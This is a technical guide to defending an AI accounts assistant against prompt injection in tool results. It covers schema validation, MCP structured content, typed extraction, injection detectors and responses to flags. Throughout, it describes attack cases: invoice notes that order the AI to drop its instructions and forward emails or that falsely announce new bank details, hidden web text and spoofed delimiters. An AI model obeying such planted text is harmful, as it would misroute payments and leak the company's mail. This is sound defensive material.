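Kumar and Pandey estimated that summarising text with a cheaper model saved about as much money as cutting it. The only comparison of quality they cite found a 60% success rate with summaries and 58% with deletion. An accounts assistant should get amounts and account numbers from the original fields, because a summary could change a digit.

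### When a partial result looks complete

Suppose the employee asks whether supplier S-118 has any unpaid invoices. The supplier has 23 invoices, and `list_invoices` returns the oldest 20, all paid. The three on the missing last page are unpaid. If the result doesn't indicate that it is incomplete, the assistant will probably reply that there are no unpaid invoices.

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found that a working research assistant for a historical archive cut search results short without any notice. A search for documents from 1920 matched 4,772, but the tool returned 20 under the heading "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries then gave three models either this kind of wording or a version that stated the true total and warned that the list was incomplete. With the first wording, 62% of answers contained an unsupported claim, such as a false total for the archive. With the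 explicit notice, none of the 120 answers did. The models had to answer from a single tool result, so agents that can search again might catch some of these errors.

Having a second model check the answer wouldn't necessarily help. Jeffries showed verifier models a false total beside the tool's output. They accepted the total in all 30 trials with the original wording and in none with the notice. Agents also often fail to notice gaps on their own. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined tools that returned no rows because of a hidden failure. Agents tried again in only 11 of 94 cases and never recovered the data. In 41% of cases, they wrongly reported that nothing existed.

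For the accounts assistant, a good notice would read: "Showing invoices 1 to 20 of 23, oldest first. 3 more are not listed. Request page 2 to see them." If the tool doesn't report a total, the application can check whether there are more by requesting 21 records and showing 20. The notice should come before the results, so that a later cut can't remove it, and outside the labels that mark the supplier's text, since a supplier could write a fake notice. AWS also advises logging every truncation, but the agent never sees the log, so it still needs the notice.

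### Short injections

A short injection passes any practical size limit. The note about new bank details is perhaps 40 tokens long, less than 0.2% of Claude Code's default limit. A limit low enough to block it would also block most genuine notes.

One false sentence can mislead a model. In Yinuo Liu's tests with contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models gave the right code 97 to 100% of the time when nothing contradicted it, but only 25 to 52% of the time when at least one sentence gave a different code. The models were small, with at most three billion parameters, and the false sentences weren't written as attacks. But a supplier's note with a new account number creates the same kind of conflict if the correct number is also in the context.

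## Checking the structure of tool results

A size limit lets through any short record, whatever it contains. After parsing a result into fields, the application can check that the result has all the expected fields and no others, and that each value has the right type and falls within set limits. For JSON data, developers usually write these rules in JSON Schema, a standard format whose schemas are themselves JSON documents. A program called a validator checks each result against the schema and passes or fails it.

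### A schema for the invoice record

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice_id":  { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 999999 },
    "supplier_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^S-[0-9]{3}$" },
    "amount":      { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 50000 },
    "currency":    { "enum": ["EUR", "USD", "GBP"] },
    "due_date":    { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$" },
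    "note":        { "type": "string", "maxLength": 500 }
  },
  "required": ["invoice_id", "supplier_id", "amount",
               "currency", "due_date", "note"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

`required` lists the fields that must be present, and `additionalProperties: false` forbids any field the schema doesn't define. `enum` lists the permitted values. The pattern for `supplier_id` requires an S, a hyphen and exactly three digits. The 50,000 limit on `amount` is only an example, and a company would set its own based on past invoices.

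JSON Schema allows almost anything by default, so mistakes in a schema tend to weaken it without any warning. If the developer leaves out `required`, every field is optional. Without `^` and `$`, a pattern can match anywhere in the value, so a supplier number followed by a paragraph of text would pass. Validators also ignore keywords they don't recognise, so writing `maxlength` for `maxLength` removes the limit on the note. The simplest protection is to test the schema with records that ought to fail.

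The date pattern accepts impossible dates such as 2026-99-99, so the application should also convert the value to a real date and reject the record if the conversion fails.

### Three records

| Field | Valid record | Malformed record | Hostile record |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoice_id` | 2041 | 2041 | 2041 |
| `supplier_id` | "S-118" | 118 | "S-118" |
| `amount` | 1840.00 | "1.840,00" | 1840.00 |
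| `currency` | "EUR" | "Euro" | "EUR" |
| `due_date` | "2026-12-11" | missing | "2026-12-11" |
| `note` | a thank-you | a thank-you | a false statement that the supplier has changed banks |
| `payment_account` | absent | absent | the attacker's account number |
| Outcome | passes | fails on four fields | fails on the extra field |

A schema is good at catching faulty exports like the malformed record, but it would miss a slightly different fault. If the supplier's software sent the bare number 1.840, a JSON parser would read it as 1.84, which is a valid amount. The application could catch this error by comparing the amount with the purchase order, but a schema can't because it describes only one record at a time.

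The hostile record fails only because it has a seventh field. It would pass if the attacker moved the account number into the note. The rule against extra fields is still useful, partly because the model also reads field names. In Kosman's test, Cursor acted on a suggestive parameter name, which suggests that a field name could carry a message even if its value were just a number.

### Schemas in MCP

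In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's definition can include an output schema under `outputSchema`, and the tool's results carry the matching data under `structuredContent`. If a server publishes a schema, MCP requires its structured results to conform to it and recommends that clients validate them.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists two relevant changes in the July 2026 revision. Structured content can now be any JSON value, such as a list or a single number, where it previously had to be an object. Output schemas can now use every keyword in the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema. The older definition listed only `type`, `properties` and `required` at the top level, so on a strict reading it did not allow `additionalProperties: false`. The protocol's accepted proposal for these changes states that implementations "must" validate all outputs against declared schemas,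 but the specification, which takes precedence, states only that they "should".

In practice many servers don't publish a schema. A June 2026 survey, *Structured Content vs Content*, covers the code of 22 popular open-source servers:

- 18 return only text
- three return structured data as well as text
- one, from the database company Supabase, declares schemas in its code and then strips them out before any client can see them

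The survey covers servers chosen to illustrate different approaches, so its counts aren't estimates for servers in general. Of the 18 text-only servers, eight send JSON as text, which an application can parse and check. The other ten mostly turn their data into prose or another format meant for reading.

The accounts team should therefore write its own schema for `get_invoice`, even if the server supplies one. A dishonest server can publish a schema that permits anything, so validating against it would show only that the data matches the server's own description.

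### The same data in two copies

MCP tools that return structured data should also return it as text. A dishonest server can therefore put a valid invoice record in `structuredContent` and an obviously hostile note in the text. A client that validates only the structured copy may still give the model the text.

This could happen in many current clients. *What MCP clients actually do with tool results* is a companion survey of the source code of 19 open-source clients.

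| What the model receives | Clients |
|---|---|
| the text copy only | 10 |
| the structured copy only | 4 |
| both copies | 4 |
| both, or the structured copy if there is no text | 1 |

When a server sends both copies, the model reads the text in 15 of the 19 clients. Some clients behave in more than one way. Microsoft's agent framework, which the survey counts twice, passes only the text to the model in its Python version and both copies in its .NET version.

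A check that rejects every result whose copies disagree would reject some results from honest servers. In one of the specification's examples, the structured copy is a list of two users with their ID numbers, and the text is a sentence giving their names and email addresses. *MCP server*, a bug report about GitLab's command-line tool, describes a larger difference. The text held a list of merge requests (proposed code changes), while the structured copy held only page numbers. Claude Code gives priority to the structured copy, so its users saw the page numbers but not the list. The client survey recommends that servers put a short summary in the text and the full data in the structured copy. This saves space in the context, but the summary is new text that no schema has checked.

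A developer who uses someone else's client can test which copy the model reads. In *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, users of Cursor describe a test server that puts a different random marker in each copy. Across five runs and three models, the model repeated the text marker whenever there was one and never repeated the structured one. In *How 'content' and 'structuredContent' in the tool response is handed*, a developer reported that ChatGPT, by contrast, appeared to use only the structured copy.

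Writing the model's text from the validated record, as recommended earlier, avoids the problem and takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
def text_for_model(result):
    record = result["structuredContent"]
    validate(record, INVOICE_SCHEMA)   # raises an error if the record fails
    return json.dumps(record, ensure_ascii=False)
```

The remaining checks run on the string this function returns. The function drops any image, audio clip or link that the server attached to the result. The `ensure_ascii=False` setting keeps accented letters as they are, so the detector scores the same characters the model will read.

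If a server returns only JSON text, the application can parse it and treat the result as the record to check. It should still write the checked record out as a new string for the model, rather than pass on the original text. JSON text can contain the same field name twice, and Python's parser keeps only the last value. If a record had two `note` fields, the application would check only the second, but a model given the original text would read both.

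### What each field can still carry

Even after validation, every field in the invoice record can hold a false value.

| Field | What could still be wrong | What the application can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice_id` | the number of a different invoice | the number the assistant asked for |
| `supplier_id` | the number of a different supplier | the supplier on the purchase order |
| `amount` | an inflated sum below 50,000 | the purchase order |
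| `currency` | pounds for a bill agreed in euros | the contract |
| `due_date` | an earlier date, so that the assistant pays this week | the agreed payment terms |
| `note` | either hostile note | nothing |

The supplier controls only the last four fields, but the server that runs `get_invoice` could falsify all six.

Only the `note` field can hold a sentence, so an attacker can use `amount` to overcharge the company but not to tell the assistant to forward emails.

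The more tightly a schema limits a field, the harder it is to fit a sentence in it. A pattern that allowed up to 100 letters and hyphens in `supplier_id` would leave room for a command. Lists need a maximum length too, because a long list of numbers could spell out a message that a model might decode.

### Passing on only the typed fields

To pay invoice 2041 if it falls due this week, the assistant needs the invoice number, amount, currency and due date, but not the note. If `text_for_model` writes out only those four fields, it drops both hostile notes before they reach the model, so no detector has to recognise them. The same function can keep the supplier number for the application's own comparisons.

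This works because the record already has separate fields. An email doesn't, so something has to read it and pull the values out. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to a second model, which reads the outside text but can't take consequential actions. It fills in a form that allows only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The agent that takes the actions sees the completed form but not the outside text.

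The idea builds on a 2023 design by Willison, in which the agent received no readable content from the model that handled outside text. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes the looser version as an extension of that strict separation. Jacob and colleagues tried it on three kinds of task that the agent can't do without learning something from the outside text.

| Task | What reaches the agent | Tasks completed, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
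|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting by email | time slots from a fixed list | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Fixing a software bug | file and line numbers, and categories from fixed lists | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

Each experiment used a single fixed attack text, so the zeros alone would be weak evidence. The better argument is that the attacker's words cannot reach the agent, however well the attacker writes them. This applies only to text that goes through the form, and the shopping agent still read the rest of each product page directly, so a dishonest seller could have put an attack in the product description.

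An injection can also affect the second model. A hostile review might make it award a score of 10, and a hostile email might make it report the wrong time slot. The form limits the damage to a wrong value in one of its fields. In the shopping test, the agent also used the median score across all reviews, so one corrupted review would usually change little. Jacob and colleagues treat false information as a separate problem that their method doesn't prevent.

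### Parsing by prompt

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) proposes a two-part method that developers can add to an existing agent without designing a form for each tool.

ParseData adds a step before and after each tool call. Before the call, the model must specify what data the tool should return, in what format and within what limits. When the result comes back, a second prompt instructs the model to extract only those values and to write "None" for any it can't find. Only the extracted values are added to the agent's context.

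CheckTool screens long text that the agent needs, such as an email it has to summarise. It gives the text to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If so, the application either rejects the text or asks the model to delete the words that prompted the call.

Yu and colleagues tested both parts on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in banking, travel and office work. They used three open-weight models and three published attacks. The table gives success rates for the most effective attack, which poses as an important message from the user.

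| Model | Tasks completed with no attack: undefended / ParseData / both parts | Attack success rate: undefended / ParseData / both parts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% / 54.6% / 48.5% | 26.5% / 4.5% / 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 49.5% / 38.1% / 28.9% | 22.2% / 1.7% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32b | 83.5% / 63.9% / 45.4% | 29.8% / 2.0% / 0.1% |

The paper's headline averages aren't comparable with these figures, because they count the runs without an attack as zeros.

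With both parts of the defense switched on, Qwen3-32b completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without the defense. Yu and colleagues attribute part of this drop to CheckTool, which mistook harmless text for a trigger and deleted information the task needed. Most tool results contain no attack, so a company using the defense would face this drop nearly all the time.

ParseData also gives weaker assurance than a form with fixed types, because a model applies the format rules and no ordinary code checks its output. That model reads the hostile text in full, so a successful attack could make it put a sentence where a date should be, and the sentence would go straight to the agent. The tests don't show how often this would happen, because they used only static attacks, meaning published texts that nobody had revised to beat this defence. A developer can catch most such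 errors by checking the extracted values against a schema, but injected text would still get through where the expected value is free text.

The quiet note is a harder problem, and Yu and colleagues concede that their method would miss it. In their example, a user asks an agent to send a payment to a doctor. The agent looks up the doctor's email address and finds a false one that an attacker has planted. The parser passes it on because it has the correct format and is the kind of value the agent expected. AgentDojo mainly tests whether an attacker can trigger an unauthorised tool call, so the low rates in the table are weak evidence about attacks of this kind.

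Other extraction methods share this weakness. *PARSE* (2026) describes a system that rewrites retrieved documents to remove instructions but must keep every fact it extracted. This rule keeps the documents useful, but it also preserves any false facts an attacker has planted, and the paper acknowledges that the design has no remedy for this.

The only way to catch a false value is to compare it with something the attacker doesn't control. *CapLite* (2026) compares values with the user's request. Before an agent makes a change such as a payment, ordinary code checks that every recipient, account and amount exactly matches a value in the request. The employee who asked for invoice 2041 to be paid never mentioned an account number, so one taken from the supplier's note would fail. The rule would also block a correct amount that the employee hadn't typed. For the accounts assistant, comparing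 the account number with the one on file would be more practical.

### When the task needs the prose

Some tasks need the original wording. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks with the form than without it. They explain that people report bugs in ordinary language, and that much of what a programmer needs is in the description. Line numbers and a category don't replace it. They needed considerable testing to find a form that worked even this well.

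If only a person needs to read the text, the agent can pass it on without reading it. Willison's design stores the text under a label, and the agent refers to the label without seeing the text. In the scheduling test, the second model saved the meeting description this way, and the application copied it into the user's calendar. An employee who asks for a summary of a supplier's email could receive it the same way. The summary might still contain a lie, but the employee could call the supplier to check.

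Sometimes the agent needs to know only what a text is about. A second model could sort each invoice note into one of four categories: thanks, delivery, change of bank details or other. The assistant would pay invoices in the first two categories and pass the rest to an employee. If the second model categorized the quiet note correctly, the note would cause a delay and a phone call. An attacker could try to disguise it as a delivery notice, but the assistant would still never see the new account number.

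Schemas and typed fields cannot help when the agent has to read prose, such as a supplier's emails during a negotiation. That text has to go through injection screening.

### Risks in the validator

When a schema comes from an untrusted server, an attacker may have written the instructions the validator follows. The July 2026 revision of MCP added rules about this risk and also allowed output schemas to use the full range of keywords.

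One danger is the `$ref` keyword, which tells the validator to fetch part of the schema from somewhere else. It normally points within the same document, but it can also hold a network address. A validator that follows such addresses will send requests wherever the schema's author chooses. The proposal behind the revision warns that a malicious tool definition could make the client contact addresses inside the company's network that an outsider couldn't reach, or download files large enough to exhaust its resources.

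Model Context Protocol's *Overview* forbids clients and servers from automatically following network references in a schema. They may offer this as an option, but it must be off by default. Anyone who turns it on should restrict it to approved hosts, or at least block private addresses, and should set time and size limits and log every address. If a reference can't be resolved and validation fails as a result, the client should reject the schema. If the client instead accepted any value for the missing part, a server could disable the check by pointing to a page that doesn't exist.

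The other danger is a schema that takes too long to process. Keywords such as `anyOf` and `allOf` combine several smaller schemas, and an attacker can nest them until a single validation ties up the processor. The Model Context Protocol recommends limiting the depth of a schema, the number of smaller schemas inside it or the time each validation may take. A time limit is the most useful because it also covers the regular expressions in `pattern`, some of which take very long to test against even a short string.

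Deeply nested data can make a parser fail before validation begins. The 100 KB limit suggested for `get_invoice` still allows arrays nested about 50,000 levels deep, which is enough to make some parsers fail. An invoice record needs only one level, so the application can set a very low depth limit and reject any result that the parser can't handle.

An accounts team that writes its own schema and stores it with the application's code avoids most of these risks. Its validator never processes a server's schema, so a malicious schema can't make the validator contact an internal address or overload it. The team still has to update the schema when the invoice system changes, or the assistant will start rejecting genuine invoices.

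## How injection detectors work and what a flag should trigger

Even with size limits and schema checks, the accounts assistant still has to read some free text, such as supplier emails. A detector scores this text and flags it if the score indicates a probable injection. The result depends heavily on the form the text arrives in, so the application has to prepare the text before scoring.

### Preparing the text

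Human visitors can't see most of the hostile text on web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections. About 70% were in places that browsers don't display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Page authors had hidden many of the others with styling. The most common methods were text in nearly the same colour as its background (2,397 injections) and text behind another element (1,860).

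*ResumeShield* (2026), a defence for software that screens job applications, parses each document again and keeps only what a browser would show. Comments and metadata are easy to drop, but white text on a white background is harder to find because the program has to compute how the page would look.

The application should remove hidden elements before it converts a page to plain text. A converter that strips the tags but keeps everything between them turns a hidden instruction into an ordinary sentence. When Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models, smaller ones obeyed up to 8% of injections in plain text, but compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Sanitising a page can remove useful text. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections on social websites, lists image descriptions among the places where injections are hidden, and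 warns that sanitising may make a search miss relevant material.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters but have no visible form. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) notes that models receive these as distinct tokens, so they can get a message that a human reviewer would miss. *enclawed* (2026), a hardened gateway for AI assistants, deletes zero-width characters and those that change text direction. It also labels any line that imitates a role marker, so that the model is more likely to treat it as quoted text.

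Short lists of characters to remove leave gaps, and the one in *enclawed* doesn't cover tag characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters and found 130 invisible. A program could delete all format characters, but Persian spelling and many emoji depend on some of them. For a short field like `note`, it is simpler to allow only letters, digits, spaces and ordinary punctuation.

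*ResumeShield* also converts look-alike letters, such as the Cyrillic "а", to their Latin equivalents. This lets a pattern list match disguised phrases, but it would garble a genuine Russian name. The application can avoid this by running the detector on both the original and converted text, then giving the model the original if neither is flagged.

Formatting also affects detectors. When Liu removed the field names from tool results, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still detected about as many injections. The accounts assistant's schema already controls the rest of the record, so its detector can safely score the `note` value alone, exactly as the model will receive it.

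### Splitting long results into windows

Most of the detectors Liu tested read 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time. Liu ran each one as documented, which for most of them meant cutting off any text beyond that limit. If the accounts assistant accepted results of 4,000 tokens and used a 512-token detector this way, the detector would not read the last seven-eighths or so of a 4,000-token email, and an attacker could evade it by putting the injection there.

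Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of detectors from Meta. The model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. The segments should overlap, because a cut between them could divide an injection so that neither half looks suspicious. For example, a 4,000-token result needs 11 windows of 512 tokens if each starts 384 tokens after the last. Any passage of up to 128 tokens then falls completely inside at least one window.

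The application uses the highest score from any window, so a long text has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each window had a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors were independent, a text with 11 windows would have about a 10% chance of at least one. Splitting text into windows also doesn't help detect an injection whose parts are far apart.

### Five kinds of detector

| Detector | What it reads | What it outputs | Cost per result | What it can't determine |
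|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | the text | matching phrases and their positions | almost nothing | whether the text gives an order or quotes one |
| Small classifier | one window of text | a score from 0 to 1 | tens of milliseconds per window | what the user asked for |
| General model as judge | the user's request and the result | the probability of "yes" | about a second | whether a statement is true |
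| Probe | the agent's internal activations | a score from 0 to 1 | almost nothing extra | whether a statement is true |
| Action test | the context, with parts left out in turn | each result's influence on an action | nothing until the agent proposes a risky action, then extra model runs | whether that influence is legitimate |

Khodayari and colleagues searched the web for prompt injections using a list of 3,963 phrases, which they built by collecting known attack wordings and swapping in synonyms. Their search algorithm looks for all the phrases in a single pass, so a longer list hardly slows it down. The search produced 31,206 matches, and about half were real injections. The false matches included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

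A phrase list misses any attack that uses other words, and its results don't show how many it missed. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the confirmed injections. That figure could make attacks seem more uniform than they are, because a search for known phrases mostly finds attacks that use them.

### Small classifiers

A small classifier is a compact language model trained on labelled examples to output a score. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes. The version with 86 million parameters was trained on attacks in several languages, and the one with 22 million suits English text and limited hardware. An unofficial copy of the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* model card gives Meta's timings for 512 tokens on a data-centre processor as 92.4 milliseconds for the larger version and 19.3 for the smaller. At those speeds,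 scanning 11 windows of 512 tokens one after another would take about 1 second or 0.2 seconds, respectively.

Prompt Guard 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Its predecessor had a separate "injection" label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped that label because it found the category too broad to be useful. The detector is therefore not meant to catch the quiet note about new bank details.

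Classifiers can also learn to react to single words. *InjecGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced PIGuard under an earlier name, found that Meta's first Prompt Guard and a detector from ProtectAI associated words like "ignore" with attacks. Both flagged a harmless sentence containing that word. PIGuard's developers designed it to reduce such errors, but it still gave the harmless password confirmation the highest possible score.

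These classifiers normally have no information about the user's request or who wrote the text. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an instruction on a website's official checkout page deserves more trust than the same words in a customer review. A classifier that receives only the words must give both the same score.

### A general model as judge

A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the user's request together with the tool result. Liu tested two judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked whether the result contained text that tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. It also told the judge to answer "no" if the text merely described a procedure or contained ordinary requests between people. Liu calculated the score from the probabilities of the judge's first word:

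score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The judges read only the first 6,000 characters of each result, so a long result has to be split for them too.

A judge's verdict depends on the question in its prompt. Liu's prompt asked about actions, so it did little to direct the judge to flag false information. Giving the judge the user's request also helps less in an action-open task, where the request rules out few of the actions an email might ask for. The judge is itself a language model reading hostile text, so an attacker can write text to manipulate it as well as the agent.

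### Probes on the agent's activations

A linear probe takes the numbers that the agent's model computes at one of its layers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability. It needs very little extra computation because the model computes these numbers anyway. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, took the numbers at the last token before the agent's reply, where they can reflect the user's request and the whole conversation as well as the latest result.

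Using a probe requires access to the model's activations. A company that runs an open model can train its own probes, but one that calls a commercial model usually depends on the provider for them. Kale and Vishwanath cite an Anthropic system card as showing that the company runs injection probes on tool results in many of its products. Training needs care because a probe can learn irrelevant cues, such as how far the conversation has progressed.

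A phrase list can stop a result before the agent's model receives it, but a probe can score the result only after the model has processed it. To withhold a result the probe flags, the application has to delete it from the context and rerun the step.

### Testing only when the agent proposes an action

The other four methods score every result, although most results never lead to anything risky. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, wait until the agent proposes an action with serious consequences, such as sending a message or changing a file. Their software then leaves out the user's request and each tool result in turn, and measures how much less likely the action becomes. For an action Y and a part of the context X:

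influence of X = (log P(Y | full context) − log P(Y | context without X)) / number of tokens in Y

By default, the software flags a tool result that influences the action more than the user's request does. Developers can set a margin to make the test stricter.

Suppose the assistant has read the quiet note and proposes to pay invoice 2041 into the new account. With the full context, the probability of this exact call is 0.6 (all the probabilities in this example are invented). Without the employee's request, the assistant has little reason to pay anyone, and the probability falls to 0.02. Without the invoice record, it would have to guess the account number, and the probability falls to one in a billion. Before dividing by length, the request has an influence of 3.4 and the record 20.2, so the software flags the record. Unlike the other detectors, this test can flag a false statement that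 contains no instruction.

The response to a flag may undo that advantage. A second model cleans the flagged result by removing malicious instructions and keeping factual data. The software also blanks out the agent's reasoning from that point on, because that reasoning may repeat the attacker's idea. The agent then chooses again, and the software carries out the new action without another test. New bank details look like factual data, so the cleaning model might leave them in and the agent might propose the same payment. For payments, repeating the test or asking an employee would be safer.

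Most commercial services don't provide the probabilities this method needs, so Kim and colleagues estimated them with a smaller open model. In a simulated shop with no attack under way, the method made the agent 38% slower, compared with 16% for PIGuard, but the agent completed 71% of its tasks, compared with 55% under PIGuard. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could split an injection across several results so that none has much influence alone. The method would also tend to flag legitimate action-open tasks, since an email that decides what the agent does will have a large influence.

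### The two invoice notes

The table illustrates how three of these detectors would probably handle the two hostile notes and one harmless note. These results were not measured.

| Note | Phrase list | Classifier trained on override attempts | Judge with Liu's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious: orders the AI system to drop its instructions and forward emails | match | high score | yes |
| Quiet: falsely states that the supplier has changed banks | no match | low score | probably no |
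| Harmless: "Please ignore our previous invoice." | match, if the list has a short enough phrase | could go either way | no |

The judge would probably pass the quiet note because the employee asked for a payment and the note doesn't request anything else. A different question, such as whether the text changes where money should go, would probably catch the note, but it would also flag every genuine notice of new bank details. That is acceptable for the accounts assistant because an employee should phone the supplier in either case.

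### Dropping the whole result

The simplest response to a flag is to withhold the result. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) uses the method from *AgentDyn* (Li and colleagues). Prompt Guard 2 scores every new tool result, and the software replaces each flagged result with a notice that data was omitted because a prompt injection was detected. The agent learns that something is missing, but it also loses all the genuine content in that result.

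The *AgentDyn* tasks involve shopping, managing code and everyday errands. Each requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction in outside text, such as a message asking it to log in before checkout. *RAISED* also includes results from AgentDojo, where the tasks seldom depend on such instructions.

| Agent and benchmark | Detector | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
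|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDyn | none | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o, AgentDyn | Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o, AgentDyn | PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDojo | none | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDojo | Prompt Guard 2 | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% |

With PIGuard, the agent failed most tasks even when nobody was attacking it, because the detector misclassified helpful instructions as injections. The attack success rate was low mostly because the agent could hardly do anything. Prompt Guard 2 did no harm when there was no attack, but under attack even its correct flags removed information the agent needed. GPT-4o then completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did undefended, and more than two-thirds of the attacks that worked without the detector still worked.

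An attacker can exploit this response to stop the assistant's work. If the assistant fetched 20 emails in one result, an obvious injection in one would also remove the other 19. The application can limit the loss by screening each email or field separately and replacing only the flagged one.

### Removing a passage

The application can also cut out the suspicious passage and keep the rest. Li and colleagues describe PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model identifies injected instructions and removes them from the result. *ResumeShield* removes passages that match its patterns and leaves a visible marker where each one was, so that a reviewer can check what was removed.

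Deleting only the injected text requires a detector that locates it. A phrase list gives the exact position of a match, but a classifier gives only a score for each window, so the application might have to delete 512 tokens to remove one sentence. A phrase list may match only the words that tell the model to drop its instructions, and deleting those words would leave in place, for example, an order to forward emails. Removing the whole sentence or field is safer. The application should then run the detector again, as after any deletion.

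### Passing the result with a warning

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent run most commands without asking the user for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an input probe that scans files, web pages, command output and responses from external tools before they enter the agent's context. When content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the system adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for, then passes both on to the agent. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the probe reads activations or text.

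A false alarm does little harm here because the agent still has all the information. A correct flag also protects less, since the hostile text is in the context and the agent may obey it despite the warning. Auto mode therefore adds a second check, in which a classifier reviews the user's messages and the agent's tool calls before a risky action. The classifier never receives the tool results or the agent's explanations, so hostile text in a web page can't reach it directly. Anthropic published error rates for this classifier but not for the input probe, so the effect of the warning alone is unknown.

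Copying the warning without the second check would give much weaker protection, because an accounts assistant that used only warnings would rely on the model not to follow injected instructions already in its context.

### Asking a person

The application can pause the task and show the flagged text to an employee. This is the only response that can bring in new facts, because the employee can phone the supplier on a known number and ask about the bank details. But it takes time and works only if somebody is available. For example, after repeated blocked actions, auto mode normally asks the user for help, but it ends the session if there is no user to ask.

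Frequent questions also make people careless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, and that many stop paying close attention. If an assistant reads 1,000 harmless results a day and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, employees will get about ten false alarms daily. They may then approve the rare real attack without checking it closely.

A lightweight detector can send its flags to a judge model first, so that fewer of them reach a person. Kale and Vishwanath assume this arrangement for probes and estimate that the second check takes about one second. At a 1% false-positive rate, a million harmless results would trigger 10,000 extra checks, which would take just under three hours of computing time.

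### When the flag is wrong

Suppose invoice 2041 contains the harmless note, "Please ignore our previous invoice", and the detector flags it.

| Response | Effect of the false alarm | Effect if the note had been hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole record | the invoice goes unpaid until somebody notices | the attack fails, and so does the payment |
| Remove the note | the invoice gets paid, but the assistant may also pay the cancelled one | the attack fails and the payment goes ahead |
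| Add a warning | the invoice gets paid, though the assistant may distrust the cancellation | the attack may still succeed |
| Ask an employee | the payment waits, and the employee spends a few minutes on it | the attack fails if the employee recognises it |

For the accounts assistant, removing the note is the best default, as it is when the detector is down. The application can send the note to an employee separately so the cancellation isn't lost. If the detector flags an email, the application could pass it on with a warning but require an employee's approval for `pay_invoice` and `send_email` for the rest of the conversation. A false alarm would then add one approval, and a real attack would still need a person to authorise the harmful step.

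### Marking outside text without a flag

Spotlighting marks all outside text, so it doesn't depend on a detector. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version called delimiting, in which the application puts symbols around the text, like the fixed labels described earlier, and tells the model never to obey anything between them. In a stronger version, datamarking, the application also inserts a special token throughout the text to mark every part of it.

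An attacker who knows the closing symbol can write it in the note and continue as if the outside text had ended. *ResumeShield* removes any such symbols from the document before adding its own. The application could also mark each result with a new random label that the attacker couldn't guess.

Google used a form of datamarking to protect its Gemini models from injections in email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes inserting a token every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. Further tests suggested that this worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an injection. A false statement about bank details has no such phrase to break up. Google checked that the marked text was still good enough for summaries, but a token in the middle of an account number could make an agent copy the number wrongly, so developers should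 mark only free text.

Delimiting has reduced attack success for some models and increased it for others. On *AgentDyn*, it reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 27.6% for GPT-4o and from 11.9% to 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, but the rate rose from 11.9% to 14.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Dhouib and colleagues also found a rise for Gemma on AgentDojo, from 39.5% to 43.9%, and the agent completed fewer tasks. Delimiters add only a few tokens to each result and can't cause a false alarm, but a developer should test them on the model in use before relying on them.

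## Choosing a detector and setting its threshold

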